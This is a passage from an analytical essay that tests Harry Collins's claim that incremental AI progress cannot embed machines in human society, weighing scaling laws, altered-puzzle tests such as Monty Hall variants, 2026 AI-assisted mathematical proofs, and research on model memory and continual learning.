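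DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a penalty of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the data would need about 100 times the computation, and its penalty would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gives to the right next token rises from about 14% to about 16%, and it could never go above about 18%. (A later re-analysis of the same experiments produced different constants, so these figures are only illustrative.)

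Developers can use such a formula to predict a large model's penalty from experiments with small ones. The laws have a good record at this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of both sides of the debate, calls them "remarkably consistent" within deep learning.

The formula also builds in diminishing returns. *Position* (2026) takes this as a sign of an inevitable bottleneck and recommends work on systems of AI agents instead. But a small fall in the average penalty can hide a large gain in ability. For example, learning that phones should be silent at funerals helps a model with perhaps a few sentences in a million, so the average hardly moves. Supporters of scaling can argue that a model gains much of its social knowledge during the last small reductions in the penalty, because it has already learned spelling and grammar by then.

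That is plausible, but the formula can't confirm it, because it leaves out most of what Collins cares about. It gives one average for a whole corpus and doesn't show which abilities a model has at a given penalty. A model could improve its average and still handle rare situations and small societies poorly. The formula applies to text like the training text, so it doesn't cover next year's slang or anything people never write down. It also describes only pretraining, while much of the recent improvement came from the post-training, reasoning and tools in the table. Even if a model reached the 1.69, and so predicted its corpus as well as possible, Collins could still deny that it was a member of society.

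The laws also don't guarantee that developers can keep going. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is about progress beyond human level, leaves open whether enough gains in quantity lead to leaps in quality, and suggests that a more central question may be whether money, technology and natural resources can keep growing through many more orders of magnitude. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, Stanford's long-running study of AI concluded in November that scaling was hitting limits. If that means only that larger pretraining runs are becoming less worthwhile, it does not show that refinements have run out too.

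The review of the debate also describes a more pessimistic view, that current architectures may be unable even to invent their successors. If that view is wrong, small steps could produce a machine that takes the large step itself, and Premise 2 would be only technically true.

### What AI researchers expect

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of the researchers who responded thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, The Decoder reported. In an accompanying report, a panel of 24 researchers listed weaknesses that included long-term planning, continuous learning and the lack of a human-like memory for events, according to The Decoder.

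This result supports Collins less than it seems to. AAAI asked about AGI, and a machine might reason well on every subject without belonging to any society. AAAI also asked about scaling, which is narrower than incremental progress. A respondent who expected success from bigger models combined with steady improvements in memory and reasoning could have answered "unlikely" while rejecting Premise 2.

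The sample has limits too. Van der Weij noted soon after publication that of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked at companies. Respondents chose which themes to answer, so the 76% could be based on far fewer than 475 people. For example, only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with bodies, according to AAAI (2025). The answers date from early 2025 at the latest, when models trained to reason were only months old.

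Some people at AI companies were more optimistic. Fortune (2025) compared the survey with the views of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI. Altman and Amodei had seen more of the newest systems than most academics had, but they were also raising money to build more of them.

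Experts don't have a great record of predicting which methods will matter. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (latest version posted in 2025), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could pick several. Cognitive science came top with 47.9%, followed by neural networks with 39.6%, faster hardware with 37.3% and large datasets with 35.5%. Nearly a third chose methods that were still completely unknown. Today's models came from combining neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, but none of the three was chosen by a majority of respondents.

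### Building the knowledge in

In the AAAI survey, 60% of respondents also thought that human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit facts and rules. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, and Ernest Davis, who worked on the Winograd schemas, made a similar case in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. They agree with Collins that deep learning by itself will fail, but they propose a different remedy, in which programmers give a machine a large store of explicit knowledge about objects, causes and people, and then let it learn more. They also suggest programming in some ethical principles by hand. Baum found their book a more authoritative critique of deep learning than Collins's.

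Collins read it just after drafting his 2021 paper and added a long postscript. He liked Marcus and Davis's tests of AI but not their proposed solution. He accepts that a machine needs some built-in foundation, since people in every culture can recognise basic shapes and patterns, but he thinks Marcus and Davis want to build in too much. He says a machine that starts with Western science and norms would have trouble absorbing other worldviews, including the odder ones within Western societies. A child born anywhere can grow up as a member of any society, so most of what a machine knows should come from the people around it.

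Collins also accuses Marcus and Davis of forgetting their own findings. Davis's tests work because everyday knowledge is too open-ended for anyone to write it all down as rules, yet their remedy is to write down more rules. They hope for AI that learns "the way a child does", which Collins says is as easy to agree with as motherhood and apple pie. He complains that they never explain how to build a machine that could occupy a child's place in society.

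So far, the evidence on this point favors Collins. Language models went on to pass most of the published common-sense tests, and they learned whatever common sense they have from what people wrote, without a hand-built store of it. But that success also counts against Collins, who had joined Marcus and Davis in treating GPT-3's failures on such tests as evidence that deep learning still had far to go. Marcus has since argued that models which use calculators and write programs are partly symbolic, and that this vindicates him. His argument has some merit, although a calculator is much less than the built-in understanding of the world that he and Davis had asked for.

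### How Collins's confidence changed

Premise 2 is Collins's firmest version of the claim. In his 2016 slides for the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, he predicted that no computer would pass a demanding Turing test "in the foreseeable future", and he worried in the same lecture that his critique was weakening. In 2018, as Conversational Leadership quotes him, he set no such time limit and wrote that no computer "will be" embedded by incremental progress. A library summary of his book is more cautious and states only that it is "impossible to foresee" sufficiently embedded machines. In the interview with Richards, he used "I don't think" to soften the claim that current means wouldn't reach Level III.

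By 2021 he was openly unsure. He still put AI a long way from Level III, but he wrote that the deep learning community might get there "through a huge increase in artificial brain capacity, maybe not". Increasing capacity is the kind of progress that will fail if Premise 2 is true. He also reported that some people who understood what a demanding test involved expected a machine to pass one fairly soon, perhaps in his lifetime.

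The 2024 paper shifted the criticism from how language models learn to what they learn from. Collins now thought the problem was that they got all their socialisation from the internet, which a developer could in principle fix by changing the source. In 2026 he and Thorne wrote that the embedding of neural nets in human groups "is not complete". They added that their arguments were "not proof against tomorrow's unforeseeable developments", because they were analysts, not prophets.

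The same paper nonetheless makes predictions of its own. It says that language-model technology "is not going to exceed human understanding" and that new failures will always appear. It also mocks AI forecasters with "von Neumann's Constant", the idea that a great breakthrough is always the same number of years away. The joke is fair to Herbert Simon, but less so to Geoffrey Hinton, whose forecast about the trophy and the suitcase came true within a few years.

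Collins has therefore moved from saying that small steps will not embed a machine in society to saying that they have not fully done so yet. This is a sensible response to the evidence, but it fits badly with his view that the gap is a difference in kind. If embedding can be more or less complete, and each generation of neural nets has come closer, he needs a reason why later generations would not become fully embedded. His best reason is that some of what members of a society know never appears in any text a developer can get, which is a claim more about access to people than about technique.

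### Dreyfus on chess, and the moving goalposts

Collins treats Dreyfus as a precedent for being wrong in a useful way. By Collins's account, Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters saw the board as a whole, in a way nobody could fully explain, while a program could only work through possible moves and replies.

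The arithmetic seemed to support him. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead by one more move for each player multiplies the positions to examine by 35 × 35, or 1,225. Following every line to the end of the game would take a computer many times bigger than the universe. But programs could skip hopeless lines, stop after a certain number of moves and estimate who was ahead. As computers became faster, looking only a little further ahead was enough to beat nearly everyone. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could examine some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

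This history is a problem for Premise 2. Dreyfus was right that chess programs didn't see the board as a grandmaster does, but he wrongly concluded that they couldn't win without doing so. They went on to win through more of the same method. Collins could be making the same mistake if he argues that machines can't match people's grasp of social context because they didn't acquire it as people do, since Level III requires only the performance. He can reply that chess has fixed rules and a definite end, while social life has neither, so calculating a little further may never be enough. The difference is real, but it was also a reason to expect machines to fail at open conversation, where they have done far better than he expected.

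Enthusiasts complain that whenever a machine succeeds at something, critics decide it never required intelligence. Collins defends some of this moving of the goalposts. When he was at school, people admired children who could do mental arithmetic and adults who could solve hard integrals. Once machines could do both, people learned that abilities nearly everyone has, such as speaking fluently, were more remarkable. On this account, the goalposts moved because people had learned something about knowledge from AI. But machines have since become fluent too. A critic who now names a different ability as the real test of intelligence should explain why before machines achieve it, or the enthusiasts' complaint will be justified. Collins says enthusiasts also move the goalposts when they use tricks to convince an audience instead of facing the hardest tests.

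Collins defends saying "never" when the claim is conditional. He wants outside critics to act as a "red team" against AI's "blue team", and to argue that the builders will never manage one thing without doing another. Dreyfus made such a claim about chess, holding that a program would never beat grandmasters without seeing the board as they do. When his claim proved wrong, people learned that chess can be won in a way quite different from the human one. Collins thinks people understand both human and computer players better partly because Dreyfus had said what he thought was missing.

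For this to work, outsiders need to find out how the builders succeeded. Collins complains that Silicon Valley companies keep their methods secret because they have to make a profit, while gravitational-wave physicists make theirs public. He is largely right about the leading companies, but the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, published an account in 2025 of how it trained its R1 model to reason.

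The critic also has to make a claim that can be proved wrong. Dreyfus's claim was, and everyone could tell, because they knew what beating a grandmaster meant and could see that the program won by searching. For people to learn as much from testing Premise 2, Collins would have to say which methods he counts as current and keep to that list when one of them does better than he expected.

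## Whether models improve or the written record does

Collins also defends Premise 2 by accepting that models do better each year but giving most of the credit to people. In their 2026 paper, he and Thorne argue that when people discuss a question and write down the answer, the next model learns it from them. Models, they write, "seem to be getting cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer". If so, rising scores show that models are catching up with what people have written, and the models are no better prepared for whatever comes next.

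Collins and Thorne sort questions by how far people have got in discussing them:

| State of human discussion | What they expect from a model |
|---|---|
| Talk among a few people, with almost nothing in writing | No basis for an answer |
| Written disagreement | Haphazard answers |
| Near-agreement in writing | Sound answers |
| So much agreement that one answer swamps everything else | Mistakes whenever the details of the question change |

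A question moves down the table as people write about it. Developers can also move it "by hand" during post-training.

The paper contains a mild and a strong version of this thesis. In the mild version, Collins and Thorne accept that better designs, larger models and post-training can improve performance, and say only that some sudden improvements come from the written record instead. This is surely true. In the strong version, models fail when asked a new kind of question that the corpus doesn't discuss, and they match PhD students at searching the literature but not at original thought. Only the strong version gives Premise 2 much support, and the main evidence for it is a puzzle about goats.

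### The Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, named after an American game-show host, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens another box with a goat in it, in this case box C. He then lets the contestant switch to box B. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car, though many people think it makes no difference.

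The host's choice gives the contestant information about B, because the host could not have opened B if the car were there. If the car is in A, the host can open either B or C, and is presumably equally likely to open each.

| Where the car is | Chance at the start | Chance that the host then opens C | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

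The last column adds up to 1/2, which is the overall chance that the host opens C. Once he has done so, the chance that the car is in A is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, and the chance that it is in B is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

In 2023 Colin Fraser wrote on his blog that he had given ChatGPT this problem and it had answered correctly. He then changed the question so that the doors were made of glass. A contestant who can see the car doesn't need probabilities, but ChatGPT still advised switching. Fraser called this the "Dumb Monty Hall" problem. ChatGPT later began to get it right. Collins and Thorne presume that it had learned from online discussions of Fraser's version, or that developers had put the answer in by hand, but they give no direct evidence of either.

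Collins then tried his own version, in which he kept the doors opaque but had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, which would show a contestant where they were. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". It is a puzzle for their strong thesis, because probably no one had written about this version before. The simplest explanation is that ChatGPT had learned something more general than Fraser's answer, for example that visible evidence of where the car is makes the usual calculation irrelevant.

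They could reply that the question about goats' droppings is only a small change from the one about glass doors. But they would then need to say how different a question must be before it counts as new, which they haven't done.

### Goats after the apocalypse

In late April 2025, they tried to write a new question themselves and put it to 20 models. In it, survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant picks A, the host shows a goat in C, and the models are asked whether the contestant should switch.

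After an apocalypse, a goat is a better prize than a car, because it provides milk and meat, while a car is not much use without petrol. The calculation is the same as before, so a contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which contains one with probability 2/3, rather than switch to B, which contains one with probability 1/3.

All 20 models advised switching to B. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that it made no difference. Collins and Thorne also put the question to people and received 14 replies. They excluded two that gave a choice without a reason, and two from people who got stuck disputing the solution to the original puzzle. All ten remaining replies, including one that read "It's about context, innit?", raised the possibility that the contestant would prefer a goat.

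With all 14 replies included, at least 71% of people raised the goat's value, rather than the 100% found after the exclusions, but the difference from the models is still very large. If people and models had been equally likely to raise it, and all the answers were independent, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 130,000. But the models' answers were not independent, because six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT, four were versions of Gemini, and all of them had probably learned from much of the same text.

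A bigger problem is that the people and the models did not get the same test. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking about the apocalypse, but gave the models only the new question. Someone who has just heard the solution will naturally wonder why they are hearing the puzzle again with an apocalypse in it. A fair comparison would have given the introduction to both groups or to neither.

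The question is also ambiguous, because the survivors have agreed to play "the Monty Hall game", in which the aim is to win the car. Three of the ten people gave an answer that depended on which prize the contestant wanted, which is probably the best response. Six said to stay, and one wanted the goat already visible in box C, which beats staying with A if the rules allow it. Two of the six wrongly put the odds at 50:50, a mistake that did not appear in the models' answers. The ambiguity therefore excuses the models' advice to switch, but not their failure to address the possibility that the contestant might want a goat.

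Also, the written record probably contained what the models needed. People have written a great deal about keeping goats, and about fictional survivors who run out of petrol. Most of the 20 models would probably have picked the goat if asked directly which prize was more useful after an apocalypse, though Collins and Thorne don't report asking them. If the models could answer that simpler question, they failed to use something they had learned, which is a different fault from never having read it.

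### Too much agreement

Collins and Thorne call this kind of fault overshadowing, a term they borrow from research on language models. It happens when the corpus contains so many copies of one answer that a model gives that answer even when the question has changed. They say the apocalypse result could be another case.

Their two main examples come from the writer Nikhil Anand. One varies Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat shares a box with a radioactive substance that may trigger its death. In the usual version, the cat has a 50% chance of being alive when someone opens the box. Anand told GPT-4o that the cat was already dead when it went into the box and asked for the probability that it would be alive the next day, and GPT-4o still answered 50%.

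The other example is a puzzle about a farmer who has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The wolf would eat the goat, and the goat would eat the cabbage, if the farmer left them alone together. The solution takes seven crossings because the farmer has to bring the goat back once. Anand removed the wolf and the cabbage, so the farmer only had to row across with the goat. GPT-4o still described a series of trips back and forth.

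Pretraining makes such mistakes likely. A passage about a cat, a box and a nuclear isotope nearly always leads to a discussion of Schrödinger's cat, so a model that predicts this discussion receives a low penalty even if it gives little weight to the word "dead". People make similar mistakes. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although they know it was Noah's ark.

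Overshadowing is a real weakness in models, but adding it to the written-record thesis makes the thesis harder to test. The thesis then predicts that more writing about a question improves a model's answers up to some point, and beyond that makes them worse when the details change. Collins and Thorne don't say how to find that point in advance, so they can explain a right answer by the amount of agreement in the corpus and a wrong answer by too much agreement.

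### Altered puzzles since then

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse question within a year or two of the paper's publication, because people would have discussed it by then. A later model's success on that question would therefore not be evidence against their argument. Tests of other altered puzzles are more useful.

Language models often fail when a familiar puzzle is changed so that its answer is different. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that looked similar but had different answers. The best models got nearly all the originals right but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the stock solution. Prompts that told the models to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. Mind Matters (2025) described a version of the Monty Hall problem with only two doors, where the host opens the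 door the contestant didn't choose and reveals a goat. The car must then be behind the contestant's door, but ChatGPT started calculating probabilities.

Some tests make models look worse than they are. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used famous puzzles that people had edited to make the answer trivial. They were told to test each edited puzzle on large models and to try another edit if the models got it right. The collection can therefore show that such failures exist, but not how often a model fails on a typical altered puzzle.

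In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models correctly answered an average of 84.9% of real riddles, but only 50.7% of questions that looked like riddles and needed a literal answer. Some of the success on real riddles came from memory, since models could complete up to 43% of them almost word for word from the beginning alone. Models that remembered more riddles also tended to solve more, as Collins and Thorne would expect.

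However, one of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped searching for a clever answer on the large majority of questions that didn't need one. Every other model kept searching more than a third of the time. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar difference between models. It included a Monty Hall variant where the contestant should not switch, and several models still gave switching as the answer. Across the study's altered problems, the models that answered without first writing out their reasoning did worst.

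The written record can't easily explain these differences. Companies choose their training text differently, but the models in each study came out at roughly the same time and could draw on much the same public discussion. The way their developers built or trained them must have made some better at noticing that a question had changed. The autumn's leading models are newer than any in the two 2026 studies, so the remaining gap may have narrowed further.

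### Proofs that were in no corpus

An altered puzzle shows whether a model can ignore an answer it has read. An unsolved mathematical problem tests the strong thesis more directly, because there is no published answer to read.

Collins and Thorne's description fitted language models well when they first became useful to research mathematicians. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped move about 100 of them into the "solved" column within a few months. Most of this help was "a kind of souped-up literature search", in which a model found an already published solution. In at least two cases, though, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

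In 2026 the original proofs became much more important. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computation. If success means solving whatever problem one is given, the model failed more than nine times in ten. But mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, so even the 9% is hard to explain as catching up with human discussion.

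Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension, and the result also settles two other well-known conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture about how little room a needle needs to turn. The key step was constructing a new auxiliary equation, according to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and by the next day had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

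The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that none has a real part above 7/8. For the standard estimate of the number of primes below 10¹⁶, the October result limits the error to very roughly 10¹⁴, while the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about 10⁸.

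Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found a proof. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written an unfinished 900-page proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, but he had not published it, so Claude is unlikely to have learned from it.

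The Riemann proof is a weaker test of what a model can do alone than the local smoothing proof, because Alpöge did much of the thinking. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with a simpler case, then steered the search towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude did more than find existing results, since it made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

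Many more proofs appeared around the same time. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI, or people with heavy help from it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and that nothing like this had happened before in the history of science. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release included proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for lucky ones.

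The speed of the improvement is the hardest thing to explain under the strong thesis. Mathematicians had been writing about most of these problems for decades, and nothing they wrote in 2026 would account for such a sudden change, but the models had changed a great deal in the same period. At least in mathematics, most of the recent improvement must have come from the models and how people used them.

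### What the written record still supplied

The written record of human mathematics still mattered. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometrical object with another from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he said that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used both this trick and two papers that had developed it. Leech and colleagues note that the paper with the 7/8 result describes its own contribution largely as making two existing methods compatible.

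Collins and Thorne could say that the intelligence was in Sauer and the other people whose methods the models used. But human mathematicians work by combining published methods too, and they get credit for seeing which ones fit together. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* of "the clever new ideas in all 372 of these papers". Collins and Thorne decline to discuss whether human understanding might also consist of absorbing what others have said. They need to, because otherwise their argument would imply that most mathematicians don't think originally either.

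People also supplied the questions. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, half-jokingly describes the new way of doing research as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pasting it into a model, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. A mathematician had to state the problem precisely and think it worth solving before a model could work on it.

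Other people then have to make sense of the answer. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This fits Collins's view that knowledge belongs to communities, because a proof that nobody can follow establishes that a theorem is true but doesn't yet change how mathematicians think.

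### The hypernormal reply

Collins and Thorne could answer the mathematical evidence by calling mathematics a hypernormal science, a field of set puzzles where they already accept that machines can contribute. They say progress in such fields is "limited by time and resources only" and requires neither creativity nor the ability to persuade colleagues.

Mathematics fits part of this description better than their own example, molecular biology. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and a program can check one written in Lean, so nobody has to be persuaded that each step is valid. But mathematicians had 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was far more than enough time, and they still expected a proof to need new ideas.

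The reply confuses fixed rules for checking an answer with a fixed procedure for finding one. Mathematics has only the rules for checking. If those are enough to make a field hypernormal, then hypernormal science can require a lot of creativity, and machines can evidently supply some of it. If a field must also have a fixed procedure for finding answers, then research mathematics isn't hypernormal, and the proofs refute the claim that models fail on new questions.

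Collins and Thorne also write that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge "must be close to being" hypernormal. If the word is used this way, no evidence could count against the thesis, because each success would only show that another field had been hypernormal all along. They would do better to say which fields are hypernormal before computers succeed in them.

This leaves a narrower claim, that models may be much less reliable on new questions when no fixed rule can settle the answer. Developers can use a program to check a proof and reward the model if it is correct, but they have no program for deciding whether a survivor would rather have a goat. Collins and Thorne contrast hypernormal sciences with those that inform policy, such as the study of Covid lockdowns, where researchers have to judge whether people will obey the rules and weigh lost schooling against lives saved.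 Collins and Thorne find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to such work.

This is plausible, and the apocalypse test is some evidence for it, at least for the models of April 2025. But even the narrower claim has exceptions. How Americans would rate a jigsaw puzzle in a lift was also a new question with no rule for working out the answer, and the models that estimated the ratings did better than nearly everyone. It may be easier for models to report a norm when asked than to recognize, without a hint, that a norm or preference matters to a question about something else.

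### Keeping half the puzzles secret

Researchers could control what gets written to find out how much of a model's improvement comes from the written record. They would need several hundred new puzzles of many kinds, each with a detail of the social setting that changes the answer. People would answer the puzzles first, with the same instructions as the models, and a panel would agree in advance on which answers were acceptable. The puzzle writers should not test the puzzles on models while writing them, or they may keep only the ones that models get wrong.

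The researchers would test current models, whose training cut-offs they know, on all the puzzles. Then they would choose half at random, publish them with discussions of the answers, and keep the other half secret. A year or two later they would test newer models on both halves and calculate:

effect of the written record = gain on published puzzles − gain on secret puzzles

Suppose the older models solve 20% of both the published and the secret puzzles, and the newer ones solve 70% of the published puzzles and 50% of the secret ones. The written record about the published puzzles would then account for 20 points of the 50-point gain on them, and something else would account for the other 30, which is also the gain on the secret puzzles. If the strong version of the thesis is right, the gain on the secret puzzles should be close to zero.

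Some of that gain could still come from the written record in a more general way, because people have published many articles about altered puzzles, and a newer model might have learned from them to check whether a puzzle has been changed. To rule this out, researchers could give copies of one pretrained model different post-training, with no new text about puzzles and no human ratings. Every copy would have been pretrained on the same corpus, so the written record could not explain a difference between them. An easier check would be to run the same model with and without written-out reasoning.

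A company may keep the questions that people send to its chatbot, so to keep the puzzles secret, the researchers should run models with published weights on their own computers, or get a firm agreement that the company won't train on the puzzles. They should also ask separately about the facts each puzzle depends on, such as whether a goat or a car is more useful after an apocalypse. If a model gets those facts right but the puzzle wrong, gaps in the written record didn't cause the failure.

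The research organisation Epoch AI already runs a mathematics test with no published answers. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems, used to track what models can do, that had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from the AI. It refused to count one solution because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and machine contributions. The same difficulty will arise in any test that lets people help, so the models in the puzzle experiment should work alone.

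## Taking part in social life: memory, continued learning and work

A model that solved new puzzles by itself would show that it can reason about something unfamiliar, but not that it can take part in anything. Someone could read thirty years of a village cricket club's minutes and know about every feud. A new member knows much less, but learns on the first Saturday that nobody parks in the treasurer's space. By August the others expect the new member to bring the sandwiches and complain if the sandwiches are late. Unlike the reader, the member takes part in the club and changes it slightly by doing so.

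Pretraining resembles the reading. If embedding requires taking part, a machine would also need at least four other things:

- a memory that lasts from one meeting to the next
- the ability to learn from each encounter, so that it does better next time
- a role that other people rely on
- correction by peers, meaning people of similar standing in the group who notice its mistakes and can get it to change

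### Where a model can keep what it learns

Suppose someone tells an office chatbot that the boss hates being copied into emails. There are three places where that information could go.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the network reads before it replies | Until the conversation ends or gets too long | Limited room |
| Stored notes | Files that software later copies back into the context | As long as someone keeps the files | Useless if the model writes down the wrong thing |
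| Weights | The network itself | Until further training alters it | Expensive, and can damage earlier learning |

During a long task, the context fills up and software replaces the older part with a summary, a process engineers call compaction. Each compaction can lose details. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of six AI agents produce a research paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one recurring problem was with memory and context.

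Changing the weights looks most like human learning, but it has the well-known drawback that new training can erase earlier learning. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it quickly lost most of what it had learned about adding one. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but companies still usually update a model's weights in occasional batches, for all users at once. Privacy is another reason for caution, since a model with information about the boss stored in its weights might reveal it to a stranger.

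Collins complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept no memory of its users once a conversation ended. A referee told him that newer models updated themselves continually, and Collins asked how. They do so mostly through stored text and web search. OpenAI began testing a memory feature that year, and in 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats. So a kind of lasting memory now exists, but it is stored outside the neural network.

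Level III is a standard of performance, so it shouldn't matter where an agent's memory is stored. A forgetful person with a good diary can still belong to a cricket club. But a diary holds only what its owner has put into words, which leaves out tacit knowledge. An agent that learned an office's customs entirely by writing itself rules would be rather like a 1980s expert system. Notes can also contain examples, though, such as three emails the boss liked and two she didn't, and a network can often pick up a pattern from examples in its context without anyone stating the rule.

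### Getting better with practice

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning as the ability to improve through sequential experience. Models were bad at this until very recently, and the change is easy to see in a board game.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the leading models showed no improvement at Earthborne Rangers over as many as 30 games, even though they could take notes. Epoch AI chose this obscure, mostly card-based game about exploring a wilderness because models were unlikely to have learned it in training. The models kept using much the same cards and making the same tactical mistakes. An expert's strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of a possible 21, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

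Epoch AI then began measuring learning in this way:

learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games without practice

In July the scores were near zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Their weights did not change during play, so the gains had to come from their notes and summaries. Outside auditors found that the earlier models had left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes.

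More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. The human comparison is rough, because only 13 people completed the experiment and their learning score compares their last two games with their first two. Still, models went from no visible learning in July to nearly human learning by the end of the year without a new kind of memory, so the July result was not a permanent limit of fixed networks.

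The game, however, has fixed rules and no other players. A newcomer to a club has to learn from cues such as a raised eyebrow, without a score. *EdgeBench* (2026) covers a wider range, with 134 tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours, and it found that agents' speed of learning roughly doubled every three months. But those tasks also give the agent plentiful feedback.

Workplaces also keep changing the tools people use. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* tested how agents perform when they gain more tools, skills or helper agents but their weights stay the same. Some agents got worse at tasks they could already do, and in the worst case performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% on one measure.

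### Experience of the world and experience of people

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think learning from experience will replace learning from human text as the main source of progress. In their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they argue that developers have used up most of the best human data, and that it can't teach a machine anything people haven't discovered. They want agents that act over months or years, in the world as well as in conversation, and that learn from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice depending on whether their health improved.

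One of their examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one.

Silver and Sutton agree with Collins that reading is not enough, but they want machines to move further from human ways of thinking, while he wants them to come closer. An agent rewarded for improving a user's resting heart rate could learn whether its health advice worked, but not whether it was tactful. Developers could include the user's reactions in the reward, which Silver and Sutton allow for. Without something like that, an agent could learn a great deal from experience and still be tactless.

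Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues are closer to Collins. In "A social path to human-like artificial intelligence" (2023), they criticise researchers for treating intelligence as a property of single agents. They think new data is becoming AI's main shortage, and that social life can supply it endlessly. In a game of capture-the-flag, for example, a team that finds a better attack forces its opponents to find a better defence, which gives the first team a new problem. Human culture has grown in a similar way, with each generation adding to what it inherits.

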